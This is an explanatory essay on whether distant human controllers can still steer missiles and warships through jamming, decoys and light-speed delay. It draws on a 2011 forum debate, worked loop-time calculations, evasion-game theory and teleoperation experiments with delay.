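# Human judgement versus automated control of warships and missiles that face countermeasures and long communication delays

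## The dispute and the terms it uses

People can control a distant missile, drone or spacecraft by radio. On Earth their orders arrive almost at once, but in space they may take several seconds, because radio travels at the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second, and a weapon could be several times that distance from the people who launched it. The dispute is over whether people that far away can still adapt when an enemy jams the weapon's radio, shows it a false target or dodges, or whether the weapon has to operate without their help. Nobody has fought a war across such distances, so the evidence comes from calculation, laboratory experiments, space missions and wars on Earth. The dispute matters to the larger argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further orders, because a rule that keeps a distant person in charge may achieve less than its supporters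 hope if that person cannot react in time.

### An argument about crews

An internet forum produced the sharpest short version of the disagreement. On 27 December 2011 a user called dikarel (2011) posted a link on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *What future space combat would really look like*. The link led to *Essay on Realistic Space Combat* by Memphet'ran (2011), a member of the Spacebattles.com forum, who allowed only technology that current science could in theory build. (One commenter dated the text to 2005, before military drones were familiar.)

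In the essay, warships rush towards each other at tens or hundreds of kilometres per second, fire dozens or hundreds of missiles and pass each other within minutes. They carry only a small core crew, some damage-control technicians and perhaps a medic or two. The crew is there "to tell the machines what to do", and the machines do the rest. Memphet'ran sees no use for a crewed space fighter, since replacing the pilot with a computer would at least double its range and the fighter would not have to return. The essay does not explain why the same reasoning would not also remove the crew from the warship.

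The comment at the top of the thread attacked that gap. Its author argued that computers would do the hard work in any case, and that choosing targets was not enough to justify bringing a crew. It would be better to leave the warship at home and send the missiles. A defender of crews answered that countermeasures routinely defeat guided missiles, even on flights of a few minutes, and that the technology of the day did not include general-purpose AI. A comment on the same side added that people on board can improvise against a forewarned and intelligent opponent, and cited Apollo 13, the crippled Moon mission whose crew got home alive.

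Most of the dispute depends on a question raised in a one-line reply, which asked how people a few light-seconds away from the missiles would help them deal with countermeasures. The people who would improvise a response are on the ship, far from the decoy in front of the missile. Even someone who fully accepts the case for human ingenuity still has to explain how it could help a missile at that distance.

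Another commenter argued that human pilots must add something, because armed forces already had them steer drones from a distance, and that people would stay at the helm "even if the helm is miles away". Critics replied that a drone is expensive and can come home, so its owners want someone who can break off an attack. They also said that in space the delay would defeat the purpose of a remote pilot. Someone else noted that no two places on Earth lie more than about 0.07 light-seconds apart. The use of drones is therefore evidence that armed forces value a pilot on a quick link, but little evidence that they would value one on a slow link.

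One participant accepted that there would be a delay but expected it to be harmless, because within twenty years, by 2031, AI would cope alone with anything likely to happen in under 20 seconds. A sceptic replied that for six decades researchers had been promising human-like AI within twenty years. Others pointed out that this was a poor answer, because the forecast concerned special-purpose weapon software, and calculating an intercept does not take a human-like mind. The sceptics' better points were that deciding where to move and what to attack is a large part of fighting, and that a signal cannot reach even the next planet in 10 to 20 seconds.

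One compromise was to send a crewed command ship closer and let it direct a swarm of drones. The ship would need heavy life-support equipment, and its crew would limit its acceleration to around ten times Earth's gravity, by Memphet'ran's estimate. It would also draw the enemy's fire, although one commenter thought the surviving drones could use software to elect a new leader. The discussion left the required distance vague. One suggestion was "thousands or millions of kilometers", but a signal takes more than three seconds to travel a million kilometres.

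Late in the exchange, a critic asked how a crewed ship would beat countermeasures better than an automated ship with the same missiles, and complained that they had not seen a single concrete example. No one then gave one. The defenders of crews may still have been right, but they had claimed that people gave a ship an advantage without showing how.

Commenters in the thread also conflated two jobs. A person might find a way around the enemy's trick, or might confirm that the object ahead is a target and that the weapon should attack it. One commenter thought only the confirmation needed a human. Delay can disrupt both jobs, but people can sometimes confirm a target before launch, whereas they can't work around a new kind of decoy until the enemy has released it.

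### Delay

*Latency*, or delay, is the time a signal takes to travel between a controller and a machine. A *light-second* is the distance light covers in one second. Someone ten light-seconds from a battle sees it ten seconds late, and an order takes another ten seconds to get there, so the *round trip* takes twenty. The *loop time* is the round trip plus the time people need to recognise a problem, decide and issue a command.

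The loop time determines the *no-correction distance*, the last stretch before the target, where a distant person's response to any new event would arrive too late. A faster weapon travels farther in the same loop time, so its no-correction distance is longer.

Delay makes weapons harder to aim as well as harder to control. Memphet'ran put the maximum useful range of a laser against a ship on an unpredictable course at about one light-second, because beyond that the gunner is aiming with outdated information. A distant missile controller also has to act on outdated information.

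### Countermeasures

A *countermeasure* is anything a target does to defeat a weapon short of destroying it. Shooting a missile down is therefore not a countermeasure, though participants in the thread sometimes confused the two. When the defender of crews said that countermeasures routinely defeat missiles, one reply was that interceptors hardly ever hit them. That may be true, but it does not address the claim about countermeasures.

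*Jamming* drowns out a radio link, navigation signal or radar with noise. One commenter recalled, without giving a source, that Iraq jammed the GPS frequency early in the Iraq war, and that American forces sent a missile that homed in on the jammer's signal. A *decoy* is an object or signal that imitates the target, such as a hot object that attracts a heat-seeking missile. *Deception* feeds the weapon false information. An example from the thread is a forged order to cancel the attack, sent over the weapon's own control channel. *Evasive movement* takes the target out of the weapon's path.

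Countermeasures affect a distant operator's role in different ways. An operator who can view the missile's sensor feed might recognise a decoy that its software accepts as a target. Jamming the control link cuts the operator off. A forged cancel order works only because the weapon accepts remote commands, so the channel that lets people intervene also lets the enemy interfere.

Memphet'ran doubted that decoys would work in space. An observer can calculate a ship's mass from its exhaust and acceleration, so a convincing decoy would have to weigh as much as a real warship, and one might as well build the real one. That would weaken one reason for sending people. But the argument applies only while the engine is running, because a coasting object has no exhaust to measure, and missile defence planners still treat decoys as a serious problem.

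### The person and the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons describe a person's role by its position relative to "the loop", the cycle of detecting, deciding and attacking.

- With a *human in the loop*, the weapon engages a target only after a person has approved it. An officer looks at the picture and authorises the shot.
- With a *human on the loop*, the weapon engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a sailor supervises an automatic gun and keeps a hand near the switch.
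- With a *human out of the loop*, the weapon engages by itself and nobody can intervene in time. A missile that picks its own target after losing contact is an example.

Delay can change a person's role in controlling a weapon without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a supervisor can order a missile to stop, but the order needs twenty seconds to take effect and the missile is ten seconds from impact. The supervisor is nominally on the loop but is in fact out of it.

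Some commanders plan to use more automation as an attack speeds up. General Michael Guetlein has said that control of Golden Dome, the missile defence system that the United States is building, can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as the threat accelerates, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*. Gopalaswamy and Dant think a person would have no time to decide on each shot when the system has seconds to separate real missiles from decoys and debris. If they are right, people would stop approving each shot when the target is hardest to identify.

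*Supervisory control* is an older arrangement in which a person sets goals and limits and the machine makes the fast corrections. SpaceX's Starlink satellites avoid collisions in roughly this way. According to Oktenli's *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (2026), they made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in six months, under a policy of moving when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds three in ten million. People chose that threshold long before any particular encounter. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* recommends the same division of work for missions that lose contact, with people fixing the purpose and limits beforehand and the onboard software acting within them. Unlike these spacecraft, warships and missiles face an enemy who would look for gaps in the limits.

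A person in any of these positions may also contribute less than the label suggests because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Someone who approves every recommendation is only formally in the loop.

### Three time scales of adaptation

"Adapt" covers responses of very different speeds, and much of the quarrel in the thread comes from leaving the speed unstated.

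*Adaptation in flight* takes seconds or minutes. A missile changes course because its target has turned away.

*Adaptation between attacks* takes hours or days. In Memphet'ran's battles, the survivors may return for another pass hours, days or even weeks later, and the crew can change the plan in the meantime.

*Adaptation between versions* means redesign, over weeks to years. Memphet'ran expected engineers to armour missiles and make them spin once warships carried defensive lasers. (A laser destroys the missile, so it is not strictly a countermeasure, but the cycle of redesign is the same.)

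A twenty-second round trip for a signal may take up a missile's whole flight, but the delay hardly matters between attacks and doesn't matter at all between versions of the missile. So the commenter who said that people must improvise and the one who said that people light-seconds away could not help may both have been right, about different time scales. Evidence that people can improvise over an afternoon therefore doesn't show whether they could help in the last ten seconds of a missile's flight.

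The US Space Force's Victus Haze exercise in June 2026, in which two companies' satellites pursued each other in orbit, gives an idea of the middle speed. OKDIARIO's *After 60 hours chasing through orbit, a US satellite intercepted another spacecraft* reports that the planners chose the target orbit at short notice, and that Rocket Lab, one of the companies, needed about four hours to calculate final trajectories, update flight software and coordinate ground stations. Nobody was jamming or deceiving the companies, so the four-hour figure applies only to work without such interference.

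### The same argument about satellites

In 2011 this was a debate among hobbyists. In June 2026 The Space Review, an online journal of space policy, published Burak Oktenli's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, which makes a similar case about real satellites. Oktenli imagines a spacecraft closing on an American early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up. The satellite has seconds to move or defend itself. An operator on the ground would not have time to see the threat, analyse the geometry, get approval through the chain of command and send the order. Oktenli concludes that delay makes autonomy a physical necessity, and he wants the Space Force to settle in advance which decisions a machine may take and who is responsible for them.

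His conclusion may be right, but the speed of light does little to support it. Light takes about 0.12 seconds to reach geosynchronous orbit, so nearly all the delay in his example comes from people looking, thinking and asking permission. A commander could shorten some of that by delegating the decision to a duty officer, but this would not shorten the ten seconds a signal takes to reach a missile ten light-seconds away.

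Defenders may also have more than the supposed few seconds of warning. In Victus Haze, which Jewett (2026) also describes in *True Anomaly Details 'Space Pursuit' in Victus Haze Mission*, the company True Anomaly's satellite Jackal took 61 hours to find, approach and photograph its target, according to OKDIARIO. That was an inspection in low orbit, and a real attacker might move faster. Still, a slow approach can give people hours to set limits and prepare a response, even if the last move leaves them no time.

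Oktenli's argument about jamming is stronger. He writes that when an enemy cuts the link, the delay becomes "practical infinity", and the operator's distance no longer matters. In Defense Daily's *SPACECOM Officials See Use For, And Threat From, Space Fires*, General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, lists jammers, cyber attacks, lasers and hostile satellites among the threats, and his deputy adds that cheap attack drones could destroy the few ground stations on which a large constellation depends. *US military practices orbital dogfighting in 1st-ever 'live fly' exercise in space* (Tingley, September 2026) reports that the command has held its first exercise with spacecraft manoeuvring through simulated contested conditions.

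The volume of decisions can also exclude people from making them. *Decisions without deciders*, in The Space Review, gives the example of satellite networks in a crisis, where software allocates bandwidth and routes traffic in milliseconds, too fast for any process that waits for human approval.

### What the thread left untested

Commenters in 2011 had plenty of physics and almost no data. The same confidence caught the eye of the writer of acoup.blog's *Fireside Friday* (2020), who noticed how readily science-fiction enthusiasts describe space battles as long-range exchanges of hyper-accurate weapons in which evasion hardly counts. That picture might be right, the writer allowed. Nobody has tried it. But several of the claims underneath the quarrel concern people, software and missiles that already exist, and evidence can settle those at least in part:

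- How much delay can a remote operator tolerate before steering becomes useless, and does it help to give the machine goals instead of movements?
- Can software handle a trick that its designers did not foresee, or only variations on those they did?
- How often have jamming, decoys and evasion really saved a target from guided missiles? "Routinely" came with no figures.
- When a distant operator did steer a weapon or repair a spacecraft, how much time was there, and was an enemy interfering?
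- If jamming cuts the link to a drone, do its operators find a way round within the same flight, by the next attack, or only with a new design?
- Do people who must approve an attack catch the machine's mistakes about what the target is, or do they add their own?

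## What a communication delay rules out, worked through with numbers

Part of the dispute over human and automated control can be settled without experiments. The speed of light sets a minimum communication delay at any distance, and from that delay we can calculate what share of a missile's flight a distant person can influence.

### The loop-time model

Let *d* be the distance from the controller to the weapon, *c* the speed of light and *h* the human part of the loop time. The loop time is then

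L = 2d/c + h

The term 2d/c is the signal's round-trip time. The no-correction distance is L multiplied by the closing speed, the rate at which the gap between weapon and target shrinks.

Meanwhile, a target that accelerates steadily at a rate *a* for *t* seconds ends up ½*at*² from where it would have been had it coasted. Because the time is squared, doubling the loop time quadruples this distance.

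The cases below assume that h is 10 seconds, a round figure, and that the target accelerates at 1 g, the acceleration of a falling object on Earth. An alert operator with a finger on a cancel button might need less time, and a decision that has to go up a chain of command would need far more.

### Three distances

In the thread that dikarel started, a commenter imagined controllers 10 light-seconds from a battle and weapons moving at 2,000 km/s. A missile would take 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes, to cover the 3 million km. The round trip is 20 seconds and the loop time is 30 seconds, so the no-correction distance is 60,000 km, or 2% of the flight. In those 30 seconds the target can shift by about 4.4 km.

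At 10 km/s, a missile takes more than eight hours to reach a target one light-second (300,000 km) away. The loop time is 12 seconds, so the no-correction distance is 120 km and the target can shift by about 0.7 km in that time. A person can intervene during almost the whole flight.

Light takes about 0.24 seconds to travel from the ground to geostationary orbit and back. This is the "massive light-time delay" in The Space Review's example. The full loop takes 10.24 seconds, and people account for 10 of them, or about 98%. If approval took five minutes, light would account for less than a thousandth of the total.

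The round-trip signal delay equals the human decision time h when the controller is ch/2 away, where c is the speed of light. For a ten-second decision, that distance is 1.5 million km, about four times the distance to the Moon. Closer in, people cause most of the delay, and training or delegation can shorten it. Farther out, reforming the chain of command would not help much, because most of the delay is signal travel time.

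| Case | Flight time | Round trip of the signal | Loop time | No-correction distance | Share of flight | Target's shift at 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-seconds, 2,000 km/s | 25 min | 20 s | 30 s | 60,000 km | 2% | 4.4 km |
| 1 light-second, 10 km/s | 8 h 20 min | 2 s | 12 s | 120 km | 0.04% | 0.7 km |
| Ground to geostationary orbit | varies | 0.24 s | 10.24 s | depends on closing speed | varies | 0.5 km |
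| The essay's fast battle, crew close behind the missiles | 250 s | 0.02 s | 10.02 s | 20,000 km | 4% | 0.5 km |

These percentages describe the time available, but a person with plenty of time may still be unable to make the attack succeed. A target that accelerates at 1 g for 25 minutes gains almost 15 km/s. The missiles in Memphet'ran's essay can change their speed by only about 10 km/s in total, so such a target would outrun them however well anyone steered. During an eight-hour flight, the target has far longer to accelerate. Both long-distance cases therefore assume either a better missile or a target short of propellant.

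Simulations of satellites at close range also suggest that propellant often matters more than decisions. *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer, 2026) tested several kinds of control software against each other in 90 combinations of thrust, propellant and other capabilities. In a plain chase, the ratio of the two sides' propellant decided most encounters. Against five of the six evading programs, the choice of pursuing program changed the chance of capture by 10% or more in at most 15 of the 90 combinations. The choice of program mattered much more when one spacecraft had to guard another. Against attackers able to reach the protected craft, a better guarding program raised the chance of a successful defence by at least 10% in 56 to 74 of the combinations.

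So good decisions seem to matter more in some kinds of encounter than in others, and a late decision would presumably do more harm in those encounters. The second point is a guess, because the experiments matched one spacecraft against another and did not test communication limits. *Cislunar Pursuit-Evasion Game on Periodic and Quasi-Periodic Orbits* (2026), which deals with pursuit near the Moon, also leaves communication delays to future work.

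### The crew in the essay is not far away

The thread's question is about people who are light-seconds from their missiles, but in the essay people are never that far from them. In the essay's fast battle, two ships approach each other at a combined 2,000 km/s and launch missiles at a range of 500,000 km. The missiles fly for 250 seconds. Each missile starts with the speed of the ship that launched it, and its own rocket adds at most 10 km/s. If the ship stays on course, the missile can be at most 2,500 km ahead of it after 250 seconds. A signal covers that distance in about 0.008 seconds.

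The delay also shrinks as the crew approaches the enemy. At launch, the crew sees the enemy about 1.7 seconds late. When the missiles arrive, the crew is just behind them and will pass the enemy little more than a second later.

Riding along with its missiles removes the light delay, but the crew still can't respond in time to the final defences. Memphet'ran expects defensive lasers to destroy most missiles in the last 10,000 to 20,000 km, and at this speed a missile crosses the last 20,000 km in 10 seconds. With h at 10 seconds, the no-correction distance is also 20,000 km, so by the time the crew responds to anything the defenders do in that zone, the missiles have hit or missed.

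A lower closing speed helps the crew only if the flight also takes longer. In Memphet'ran's slower battle, with a closing speed of 60 km/s, the no-correction distance falls to 600 km, but the missiles still fly for 250 seconds, so the crew still cannot correct their course during the last 4% of the flight.

The delay is long only if the controllers stay far behind the missiles. They could launch the missiles from home on a large booster, as a commenter in the thread proposed, or release them from a fast ship and then brake. In either case the ten-light-second figures apply, and the controllers avoid the enemy's fire but give up another 20 seconds of control.

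### A late report leaves many possible positions

*The Problem of Aiming and Evasion* (Rufus Isaacs, 1955) considers a bomber attacking a battleship that turns unpredictably. It treats all the delays, including aiming and the bomb's fall, as a single lag. If the bomber last saw the ship a minute before the explosion, the ship may be anywhere in a circle whose radius is the distance it can travel in a minute, which at 30 knots is a little over 900 metres.

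*More on Emission Games* (Washburn, 2020) describes how B-17 bombers attacked the Japanese carrier *Hiryu* from 20,000 feet at the Battle of Midway. The bombs took on the order of a minute to fall, which gave the ship time to move, and all of them missed. During the Cold War, the United States considered driving nuclear missiles around its south-western desert so that they could move during the half hour or so a Soviet missile would take to arrive. That delay was some thirty times longer, but the warhead would also destroy a much larger area, so a delay has to be judged against the weapon's lethal radius.

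Each extra step of lag lowers the attacker's best chance of a hit. Isaacs simplified the ocean to a row of points on which the ship must move one place left or right at every step. If the bomb takes one step to fall, the ship can be in two places and the bomber's best chance is 1/2. With two steps there are three possible places, and Ferguson's *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag* gives the best chance as about 0.38. With three steps there are four places, and Ferguson could only place the best chance between 0.284 and 0.294. The exact value was still unknown when Washburn wrote in 2020.

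The bomber's chances of a hit fall a little more slowly than the number of places the ship could reach grows. To make every place equally likely, the ship would have to favour long straight runs, because only a straight run reaches the outermost points. A bomber that noticed this could wait for the next run and extrapolate, so the ship has to compromise between being hard to predict now and hard to predict a moment later.

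The target would escape part of this handicap in the essay's version of space. Memphet'ran expects both sides to see everything, so the target could watch the missile coming and count down to its arrival. Washburn (1971), in *An Introduction to Evasion Games*, notes that the problem is hard only because the ship doesn't know when the bomb has been dropped. If it does know, it can move to a random point within reach, and the chance of a hit is the lethal area divided by the area the ship could have reached.

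Suppose a missile has no sensors of its own and relies entirely on what distant people last saw. If its warhead kills within 100 metres, it would hit a target accelerating at 1 g about once in 50 tries after a 12-second lag, and about once in 1,900 tries after a 30-second lag. This is the worst case for remote control. Nobody would build such a missile if a seeker that could follow the target was available, and the 4.4 km miss in the table applies only to a weapon that no person or machine is steering.

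Isaacs's sum of delays also applies to fully automatic weapons. A commenter in the thread calculated that a gun firing at a tenth of the speed of light, at a ship one light-second away, would have to aim 11 seconds ahead, because the ship's light takes one second to reach the gun and the shot takes ten to reach the ship. By the same method, a laser has a lag of two seconds, though the commenter allowed it only one. A ship accelerating at 4 g could move about 80 metres in two seconds, which makes Memphet'ran's one-light-second limit for lasers look reasonable.

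More recent work has applied the idea to pursuers that can steer. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyses defenders who chase attackers across a plane and always see them a fixed time late. The defenders are faster, but they can at best reach the place where an attacker used to be. If the attacker has already moved beyond the defender's capture radius, the chase could go on for ever, so Zhao and colleagues assume a capture radius larger than the distance an attacker can move during the delay. A distant controller is in a similar position, but its orders also take time to arrive.

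Letting the missile steer itself shortens the delay but does not eliminate it. When a target turns sharply, the missile's software needs a little time to distinguish the turn from noise in its measurements. *Comprehensive Approach to Directly Addressing Estimation Delays in Stochastic Guidance* (Mudrik and Oshman, 2026) shows that the missile relies on outdated information during this interval, and that its software should predict a range of possible outcomes instead of one. A well-timed turn can take advantage of the delay and cause a substantial miss. The paper proposes software that estimates how outdated its own information is. Because this delay comes from noisy sensors, removing the human controller would not eliminate it.

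### Questions that can wait

A 30-second lag would certainly ruin any attempt to steer, and one commenter in the thread thought it would also ruin a commander's view of the battlefield. But a 25-minute flight has room for 50 consecutive 30-second loops, and the answers to some questions change slowly enough for that to be useful.

A person light-seconds away can still judge whether the object ahead is a warship or a freighter, which ship in a group matters most, and whether the attack should go ahead. The first two answers usually stay the same throughout the flight. The third may change, but over minutes or hours, as governments negotiate or new intelligence comes in. The delay is a problem for decisions that depend on what happens within seconds, such as predicting the target's exact position five seconds from now or choosing between two objects that have just separated.

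The deadline also depends on where the news comes from. Suppose the controllers in the ten-light-second case learn of a ceasefire while the missile is in flight. They need ten seconds to decide, and their order takes another ten to reach the missile, so they can call off the attack until the missile is 40,000 km from the target. If the reason for stopping is something the missile's sensors detected, the data takes a further ten seconds to reach the controllers, and the limit is 60,000 km.

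A change of target takes longer than a cancellation, because the missile then has to move. If the real ship is 4.4 km from the decoy and the missile can accelerate at 10 g, the shift adds about 9.5 seconds. At 2,000 km/s, that extends the practical limit to nearly 80,000 km. The simple formula leaves out this manoeuvring time, so it somewhat overstates what a distant controller can do.

Even when an order can arrive in time, the evidence behind it may be poor. In the ten-light-second case, the missile takes the last picture people can use when it is 60,000 km from the target. At that distance, a telescope with a one-metre mirror, which would be large for a missile, can't distinguish details much smaller than about 40 metres in visible light, so a whole ship might appear as a few blurred dots. In the slow case, the last useful picture comes from 120 km, where the same telescope could show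 details of less than ten centimetres. With a faster missile, people have less time at the end of the flight and must also judge the target from farther away.

### An enemy who waits

All this assumes that awkward events are spread evenly over the flight, but an intelligent enemy would choose when they happen. If a person can respond to a new decoy during the first 98% of the flight, the enemy has a reason to release it in the last 2%.

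In the ten-light-second case, the enemy releases a decoy 29 seconds before impact. The controllers see it 19 seconds before impact. They recognise the trick, agree on a response and send the order with 9 seconds left. The order arrives one second after the missile has hit the decoy. The controllers make no mistake, and the order would also arrive too late for a slower missile with the same timings.

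The enemy has to know when the safe period begins, but could probably work it out. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attackers know the defenders' delay, and suggest that they might infer it from standard equipment or earlier reconnaissance. An attacker who knows the delay can also predict the defender's next moves, because they depend on positions the attacker has already shown. In space, the enemy could calculate the light delay from the range, but the crew's response time is harder to estimate. A crew that needs five seconds instead of ten would get its order to the missile four seconds before impact, which is enough time for a cancellation, though probably not for a shift of several kilometres.

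The enemy also has a reason not to wait too long. A decoy that accelerates away from the ship at 1 g is about 4 km away after 29 seconds but only 20 metres away after two, so if the enemy waits until the very end, the missile may hit the ship anyway. The best time for this kind of trick is soon after the distant controllers have lost their chance to respond. Cutting the loop time from 30 seconds to 12 reduces the possible separation from 4.4 km to 0.7 km, so the controllers can limit the deception somewhat even if they never see it.

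Before the missile enters the no-correction distance, the controllers can also tell it what to do if the target appears to split in two, or order it to break off if it can no longer identify the target with confidence. This is supervisory control, and it works for tricks that somebody has thought of. For an unforeseen trick, people could hold back some of the missiles. If a second group follows more than 30 seconds behind the first, the controllers can see how the decoy worked and send the second group a correction before it arrives. At 2,000 km/s the groups would be more than 60,000 km apart. This is a concrete example in favour of crews, which nobody in the thread offered. However, the tactic sacrifices the first group, gives the enemy's lasers time to recover between attacks, and may fail if the enemy has a second trick.

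### The price of moving closer

Moving the controllers from ten light-seconds away to one cuts the loop time by 18 seconds, and moving them the rest of the way saves only two more. A command ship at about one light-second would therefore get most of the benefit. Deciding faster helps relatively little at long range. Halving h from ten seconds to five shortens the loop by a sixth at ten light-seconds, but by almost half between the ground and geostationary orbit.

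A crew one light-second away should also be reasonably safe from the enemy's lasers, which Memphet'ran expects to be effective against hardened targets at no more than 40,000 to 100,000 km. Missiles could still reach them, since their range in the fast battle is 500,000 km. The crew would have to be defended, and their ship would need propellant to escape, which adds mass.

Keeping a command ship one light-second behind missiles flying at 2,000 km/s is harder than getting it there, because the ship must fly at almost the same speed. Unless it turns aside, it will reach the enemy two and a half minutes after the missiles do.

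## Experiments on remote control with a delay

The loop-time model predicts how late a distant person's order arrives, but it represents the person as a fixed ten-second pause, so it doesn't show how well people steer when they see the results of their actions late. Engineers have tested this since the early 1960s, mostly with robot arms and vehicles.

### Move and wait

*Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people used a simple remote-controlled gripper to grasp a small block, at delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. William Ferrell then tried more complex tasks. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reports that most operators, without prompting, coped with the delay by making a movement, stopping until they could see its result, and then making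 the next one. Ferrell called this "move-and-wait".

Because the operator pauses after each movement, the time a task takes is easy to estimate:

T ≈ T₀ + N(d + r)

Here T₀ is the time the task takes without a delay, N is the number of pauses, d is the round-trip delay and r is the operator's reaction time, about 0.2 seconds. A task that takes 5 seconds without a delay and needs six pauses would take about 27 seconds with a 3.5-second delay.

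Ferrell's gripper could make only three kinds of movement, so Black (1970), a student of Sheridan's, repeated the work with an arm that copied the motions of a human arm and hand (*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*). Black produced a 3.5-second delay by running video tape from one recorder to another 26 inches away. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg in 360 trials, half of them with the delay. All three moved and waited, although they knew nothing of the earlier studies.

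The tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay. Final alignment took up a larger share of the time, because it needed many small movements and a pause after each. The students found it hard to judge depth on a television screen. Without a delay, they could move the arm quickly back and forth until it looked right, but this was impossible when the picture was 3.5 seconds old. Waiting was also a problem, because breathing alone could move the operator's hand enough to spoil a careful alignment.

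*A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays* (Pennington, 1983) tested delays of up to two seconds at NASA. Four people lined up a simulated probe with a series of holes, and they began alternating between moving and waiting at the shortest delay, a quarter of a second. The delay did not affect how accurately they aligned the probe, but the time they took increased linearly with the delay, as Ferrell's work had suggested. With the better of two control systems, a run of six insertions took about 137 seconds plus 145 for each second of delay. With the worse system, which made people control the arm joint by joint, it took about 460 seconds plus 399 for each second of delay.

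By those formulas, an operator with good controls and a two-second delay would finish in 427 seconds, sooner than an operator with poor controls and no delay. So the design of the controls can matter as much as the distance. But the holes did not move, and Pennington had told the participants that accuracy mattered more than speed.

### Why continuous steering fails

Suppose a remote driver sees a car drifting left and steers right. Until the delay has passed, the picture still shows the car drifting left, so the driver steers further right. By the time the picture shows the car straightening, the car is already crossing the road to the right. The driver steers back, again too late and too hard. Prakash, Vignati and Sabbioni (2023) note in *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* that such overcorrection can make the vehicle oscillate and even lose stability.

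A simple equation shows when this happens. Let x be the vehicle's distance from the path it should follow, and let k be how strongly the operator corrects. At k = 0.1 per second, an error of 10 metres on the screen prompts a correction of 1 metre per second. With a delay d, the operator responds to the error as it was d seconds ago:

dx/dt = −k · x(t − d)

If the correction rate k multiplied by the delay d is below about 0.37, the error dies away smoothly. Above that, the vehicle swings from side to side, and above about 1.57 each swing is larger than the last. With a half-second delay, k can reach about 0.74 per second before swinging starts. With a 20-second delay, the limit is about 0.018 per second, so the operator can make only very gentle corrections.

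These limits are rough because real operators look ahead and learn from experience. But *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* also describes delay as limiting how quickly an operator can respond to changes, and a tracking experiment with a human operator supported the calculation.

Waiting solves the problem because each movement starts from an up-to-date picture, so the operator never corrects the same error twice and the errors shrink. If every movement misses by a fifth of its length, a 100-centimetre movement leaves an error of 20 centimetres, the next leaves 4 and the third leaves 0.8. Ten times the precision therefore takes only one or two extra movements. This fits Ferrell's finding, which Black summarises, that task time rises with the logarithm of the ratio of distance to permitted error.

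The method works only if nothing else changes during the pause. If the target moves while the operator waits, the next movement starts with a new error, and further movements can't remove this error while the target keeps moving unpredictably.

### Delays of less than a second

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the delay at which people begin to struggle. Ten participants used a joystick to drive a simulated robot along a route, with delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Scalp electrodes picked up changes in brain activity at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds. Slow (theta) and fast (beta) waves at the front of the head grew stronger and alpha waves farther back grew weaker, a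 pattern that other researchers have linked to mental effort.

Chen and colleagues found no further significant change between 400 and 500 milliseconds, and they concluded that people had reached the limit of the mental effort they could devote to the task. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The study had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference, and the uncertainty ranges for the last step were wide.

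Longer delays continue to harm performance in other tasks. In *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) had people drive a simulated car around a 622-metre course. The drivers were about as fast with a 200-millisecond delay as with none, but each lap took about 16 seconds longer at 400 milliseconds, 29 at 800 and 40 at 1,000.

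A signal's round trip between any two places on Earth takes at most about 0.14 seconds, less than the delay at which either group of drivers slowed down significantly. But equipment often adds more delay than distance does. Zhang and colleagues measured delays of 0.18 to 0.55 seconds on a radio video link in an industrial district. For robots in Earth orbit, *Teleoperation With Time Delay*, by Penin and Matsumoto, gives a usual total delay of 7 seconds, nearly all of which must come from relays and processing.

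### Prediction and supervisory control

A *predictive display* shows the operator where the machine probably is now. A computer takes the machine's last report, adds the expected effect of the commands already on their way, and draws the result. Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966), in *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, tried this with thirty people who steered a vehicle at only 2 to 5 miles per hour with a 2.6-second delay, about the time a signal takes to reach the Moon and return. In a more recent experiment with 57 participants, which Zhang and colleagues cite, a simple predictive display improved performance by 20%.

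The display can be only as accurate as the computer's model of the machine. Prakash and colleagues note that a slippery road or a crosswind makes the display's predictions worse, because the operator's computer receives no information about either until the delayed report arrives.

Supervisory control deals with this by moving the fast corrections into the machine, which can sense the crosswind at once. In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed it as a way around the delay. *Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993), a review of thirty years of research, describes options ranging from a robot arm that controls how hard it pushes when it touches something to more general automation at the remote site. Sheridan, as quoted in *Space Telerobotics* (Fong et al.), called such a machine a "telerobot". It acts as a robot for short periods, and a person watches it and reprograms it from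 time to time.

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary remote driving with a mild form of supervisory control. In the second mode, the driver still used a steering wheel and pedals, but software in the car combined the commands with a laser scan of the road to predict the path the driver wanted. The software discarded the part of the path that was already out of date, and the car steered itself along the rest.

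With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the system made driving slightly worse, because its prediction errors did more harm than the delay. At longer delays it recovered part of the lost performance, averaged over lap time, accuracy and steering effort. *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that also tracked the driver's eyes. Drivers look towards a turn before they steer into it, so the software could predict the turn sooner.

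| Delay | Share of the damage undone, using commands and laser scan | Share undone with eye tracking added |
|---|---|---|
| 400 ms | 30% | 60% |
| 600 ms | 49% | 71% |
| 800 ms | 41% | 61% |
| 1,000 ms | 27% | 41% |

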